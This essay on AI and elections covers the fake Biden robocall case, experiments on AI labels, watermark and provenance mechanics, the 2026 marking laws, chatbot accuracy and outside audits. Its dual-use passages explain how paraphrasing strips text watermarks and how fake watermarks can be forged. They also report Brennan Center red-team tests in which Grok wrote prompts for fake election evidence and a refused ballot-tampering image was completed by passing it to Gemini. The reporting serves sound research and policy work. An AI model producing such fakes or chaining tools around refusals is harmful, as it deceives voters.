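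State prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but testified that he wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, and that the recording never gave his name. A jury acquitted Kramer on all counts in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

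But Kramer lost a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters. A magistrate judge concluded in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that he was liable under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state election laws, and recommended awarding each voter $7,500. The district judge then ruled for the plaintiffs on all four claims and barred Kramer from running similar robocalls, according to the League of Women Voters. Kramer never appeared in the case, so the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual allegations and nobody argued his defenses.

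Existing laws covered this fake audio mostly because Kramer sent it by telephone. If he had posted the same recording on social media, the caller ID law, the consent rule and New Hampshire's telephone rules would not have applied.

One of the state laws was itself a disclosure rule, requiring recorded political calls to identify who is behind them and who paid. The plaintiffs could establish a violation by pointing to the missing information, without proving that the call had fooled anyone or kept anyone from voting. This lighter burden of proof is a practical argument for the voice-cloning disclosure rules that Persily favors, since prosecutors had failed to convince a jury of the more serious offenses. But no such rule would have produced an honest call, because a caller who deliberately displays someone else's telephone number will not disclose that the voice is cloned. The three voters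 in the suit all recognized the fake without a label and voted.

### What labels do to viewers

A label on a political advertisement should make viewers less likely to believe a fabricated scene, ideally without making them distrust a candidate who used AI harmlessly. Experiments suggest that labels have a modest effect on belief and also make viewers trust honest users of AI less.

The strongest evidence on how labels affect belief comes from a study of social media posts. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI images that had circulated online, some with labels and some without. In the first experiment, labeling an image as AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabeled group to about the 44th. Labeling it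 "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" had nearly twice the effect. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Labeling an image only as AI-generated had little effect on people's stated willingness to share it.

Labels do less to weaken written arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans. Almost everyone who saw an authorship label believed it, but the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. A photograph persuades because viewers think the event happened, whereas the quality of an argument for a tax cut does not depend on who wrote it.

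Researchers at New York University tested labels on political advertisements by showing people advertisements for invented county commission candidates with Michigan's required label, Florida's or none. About a thousand people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Scott Brennen, who led the work, described the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Labels lowered viewers' opinion of candidates who used AI, but the effects were small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label. In attack advertisements, the label hurt the attacker, which may deter campaigns from making fakes, but it did nothing for the candidate under attack, whose reputation it is supposed to protect.

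The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation tested the effect of disclaimers using two versions of an advertisement for an invented mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one made without AI. It showed each version with and without a disclaimer. Approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, and viewers became more distrustful even of the version made without AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in fewer disclaimers, but the finding fits Brennen's. It also matters for Persily's argument because he fears general suspicion more than individual fakes, and here the disclaimer made viewers distrust an advertisement that contained no fake.

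The penalty may also fall more heavily on challengers. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that incumbents' campaigns produced about 20 percent less detectable AI content than challengers' campaigns, though the absolute gap was small. A label that reduces trust would offset some of the help that AI gives Persily's poorly funded challenger.

### When every advertisement carries a label

Another objection is that broad labels become meaningless. If a state required a label on every political advertisement that used generative AI, an ad with an AI-generated sunset would carry the same notice as one with an invented confession. Once campaigns used AI in most of their production, the notice would appear on nearly every ad and viewers would stop learning anything from it.

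Defenders of labeling can reply that this is a reason to draft carefully. AB 2355 already exempts trivial edits, and Michigan requires its label only on deceptive uses. Michigan's wording is also more useful, because viewers learn that the video "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur." But under a narrower rule, somebody must decide which uses are deceptive, and a campaign that expects a label to reduce voters' trust in it has a reason to decide that its own uses are not. Voters may also dislike the narrower rule. Brennen told Marketplace that participants in his experiment supported it less than labeling every use of AI or banning deceptive uses outright.

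## Watermarks, platform policies and outside audits

A label on an advertisement depends on the campaign admitting that it used AI. A watermark is a visible or hidden signal that the AI tool puts into the content, so in principle it also covers clips whose makers don't disclose their use of AI. Persily encouraged watermarks despite his doubts about their practicality and speed. In his slides, he also asked more broadly to know "how AI tools are being used and by whom," including open-source tools.

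### How the signals work, and how they get lost

A chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a set of likely ones. In a simple text watermark, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as favored at each step, and the software chooses those words slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favored words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would be favored by chance, give or take seven. A count of 140 is very unlikely to be chance. Image watermarks work similarly, with tiny changes to the pixels in a pattern that the company's detector looks for.

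Editing weakens the pattern. Paraphrasing the 200 words, for example, replaces many of the favored ones and moves their count back toward 100. Srinivasan (2024) writes in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that watermarks are harder to erase or forge than other ways of identifying AI content, but that a motivated person can still do it. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that changing a few characters or paraphrasing a short passage can defeat Google's SynthID watermark in text.

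A provenance record is data attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how it was edited. The camera or AI tool writes the record and adds a cryptographic signature tied to that exact file. Software can then check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the file since. But the record is separate from the image itself, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and a website can remove it during an upload.

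Viewers can infer little from the absence of either signal, because most genuine photographs have neither. A false signal could be worse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* warns that bad actors can create fake watermarks that fool many detectors. A politician's aide could add one to a real photograph and exploit the liar's dividend, dismissing the photograph as fake with what looks like technical proof.

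Persily's doubt about speed is also reasonable. In a report carried by RNZ (2025), AFP traced a fake photograph with more than a million views to a web developer in the Philippines, who had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator. He added an "AI generated" notice only after seeing how widely people had shared it.

### Models that anyone can modify

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer may include a watermark, but users who run the model themselves can usually remove it. Even if a law bound the ten largest AI companies, a determined propagandist could therefore still use other tools.

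On the podcast, Persily called open models perhaps the biggest question in AI policy. He told Stanford Engineering that users could already choose from more than 60,000 variations on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. He valued the competition that open models bring, and the chance for countries without billions of dollars to adapt a model to their own needs. But he also blamed open image models for a surge in AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which he thought nobody could now undo. He considered it a mistake to treat AI like social media, as a few companies that a government can simply regulate.

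Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, draws a firmer conclusion from similar fears, arguing that open models should get no exemption and that developers should be liable for foreseeable misuse. Liability might make companies more cautious about future releases, but it would do nothing about copies already on people's computers. It would also burden the small developers whose competition Persily welcomes. That burden is harder to justify for election fakes than for abuse material, since the record of 2024 shows so little deception of voters.

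### Compulsory marking in 2026

Marking AI-generated content has since become a legal duty in the EU and California, where new transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026, under the AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act. California requires AI companies with at least a million users to put identifying data in the images they generate and to offer a free public detector. In Europe, 82 signatories of a code of practice agreed to build detectors, and every provider had until December 2 to make its content detectable in some way, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*.

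California's requirement to embed hidden data applies to makers of AI tools rather than to people who post, and the data doesn't change the visible message. Both features should make the requirement easier to defend under the First Amendment than a label that a speaker must display.

Compliance has been poor so far. Indicator, which covers digital deception, and the human-rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies and found no dedicated public detector at seven. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognized every image its own AI tool had made. In a German test of fake news posts that Notebookcheck described in August, only one provider put a visible label under the image.

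Srinivasan explains that each developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. Even with perfect compliance, a voter checking a picture would therefore have to try one company's tool after another. If none of them found a watermark, the picture could still have come from an open-weight model.

General detectors, which don't depend on one company's signal, can instead mistake real images for AI-generated ones. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five of them for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The tools mislabeled authentic images as AI-generated 13.33 percent of the time on average, and one did so 40 percent of the time. Voters who relied on these tools to be careful would wrongly reject some real pictures, which is the harm Persily fears most.

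### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran the most detailed election tests of AI tools between February and August 2026. Its researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, using material from election deniers' social media feeds, and asked six chatbots about claims such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. All six rejected every theory, even under repeated questioning. But Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

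The researchers then tried to create fake evidence for the same theories. They asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake images and other media. Most refused, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, wrote them. When the researchers fed such prompts to image, video and audio tools, every tool produced some convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even about images they had made. Norden said some credited the pictures to real photographers.

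Some refusals were easy to get around. Ahmed says that Runway, a video and image generator, made a scene of mail-ballot tampering but showed ordinary mail instead of ballots. The researchers then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which added the ballots. So even a company that enforces its own policy perfectly can produce most of a fake that a competitor's tool will complete.

The Brennan Center repeated the image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind six generators, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered the fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had dropped the visible watermark it used in the spring. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

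California's law had not fixed the recognition problem either. Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots weren't checking for the digital labels the law requires. Norden named Gemini as the exception. After August 2, Gemini read the data in the file, did better, and told users to consult other sources.

These tests measure what the tools will produce for someone trying to misuse them, not how often people misuse them or whether voters believe the results. They support Persily's guess that existing countermeasures may work for text, but they give little reason to rely on the companies' safeguards for images.

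### What platforms may do, and what they stopped doing

Because the First Amendment binds only governments, a social media platform may ban every deepfake of a candidate, including parody that no state could ban. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws against alleged platform bias, the Supreme Court also said that choosing and arranging posts for a feed is protected expression. Officials may try to persuade a platform to remove something, but under *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) they may not coerce a private company into suppressing speech for them.

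Platforms have the most legal freedom to act against election fakes, but Persily's account of early 2024 describes their declining will to use it. His slides begin with Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, which he thinks widened the range of safety policies that other platforms could get away with and weakened their cooperation. He attributed the industry's cuts in safety and election staff to investigations, lawsuits and the platforms' own mistakes, such as their handling of stories about Hunter Biden's laptop and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. Platforms had suppressed claims that later looked true or at least plausible, which is a reason to be careful about asking them to police fakes again.

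The following month, at the Munich Security Conference, major technology companies promised to limit AI's harm to elections. By August 2026, Norden could no longer find the agreement's website or any recent reporting on how the companies were keeping it. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* calls AI companies' rules on public figures a patchwork. According to Grok's reply to the Brennan Center's researchers, its list of disallowed activities did not include election disinformation.

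Staffing matters here because a watermark has no effect unless someone acts on it. In Proof News' *AI Watermarking Is Not Going to Save Us*, the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman argues that platforms need staff who can work with election officials to verify content. Norden told Hendrix that the officials had also lost help, since the federal cybersecurity agency had withdrawn its training and free services from them and many of the people they used to work with had been fired or pushed out.

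### Polling places and "a fool's errand"

In a single line on one slide, Persily calls banning AI tools for politics a "fool's errand" and advises curbing chatbots on critical facts such as polling places. He doesn't specify on the slide who should curb them, or whether he means bans by law or by company policy.

In January 2024, the month Persily presented his advice about chatbots, election officials and researchers tested five AI models on voters' questions. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reports that more than half of the answers were inaccurate. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that chatbots were prone to suggesting polling places that did not exist. OpenAI had promised to send people with such questions to CanIVote.org, but Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* found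 that none of the GPT-4 answers mentioned the site.

Chatbots have become much better at answering election questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports error rates of 8.2 percent for ChatGPT and 6.9 percent for Google's AI answers in the fall of 2025, and no verifiable errors in 402 answers early in 2026. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2 percent of its answers about polling places, which is Persily's example, but in only 33.6 percent of its answers to other questions. Its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time. The second round covered only three states, so its results may not hold in others.

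Results from other tests look worse because the questions covered different subjects. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which tested six models, found that none affirmed misleading claims about voting more than 4 percent of the time. Chatbots can send people to an official source for polling places, and old conspiracy theories have years of published rebuttals. Neither resource exists for a new accusation against a candidate, which may be why Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the false claims about Talarico. Persily's advice about critical facts would not have covered those claims.

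Persily's remark about bans has held up. His presentation included a demonstration of Ashley, an AI caller built by Civox, and such tools have since spread. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these tools may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Persily may have meant a legal ban, which would restrict much honest political speech, or a company ban, which a campaign could get around by switching to another company or an open-weight model.

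### Private auditors, modeled on finance

For AI companies generally, Persily proposed a system like financial auditing. On the podcast he said private auditors should examine whether models behave as their makers promise, so that companies aren't "checking their own homework." The companies would pay the auditors, and the government would regulate the auditors to limit conflicts of interest. He thought governments lack the expertise to supervise AI directly, which would make Europe's "command and control" approach very hard to carry out, but he also opposed giving technologists free rein.

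In his slides, Persily also recommends audits for political and racial bias and for accuracy. The tests by the Brennan Center and States United are a rough version of the accuracy audits, but outsiders can test only what a product shows to the public. An auditor with legal access could also inspect internal safety tests or learn why Gemini's visible watermark disappeared.

Auditors need a standard to audit against, however, and AI auditors, unlike accountants, mostly lack one. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* points out that no common test exists for how well a watermark survives editing. A company can therefore adopt a weak watermark and claim compliance without anyone being able to verify it. Accuracy about polling places is relatively easy to score. Political bias is the hardest to score because the auditor must first decide what a neutral answer would be. If the government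 defined neutrality, it would face an obstacle in *Moody*, where the Court said a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not yet settled how far that protection extends to a chatbot's answers.

Persily conceded that conflicts of interest "are always problems." Arthur Andersen, for example, audited Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and approved accounts that hid the company's debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors and barring them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Those rules still let a company choose and pay its auditor. A stricter design for AI would have a regulator assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund.

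Either version needs officials who can recognize a bad audit. That takes fewer experts than testing every model, so Persily's argument about government capacity favors auditors over direct supervision. Auditors could also do little about an open-weight model after its release, because the person who downloads and alters it has made no promises for them to check.
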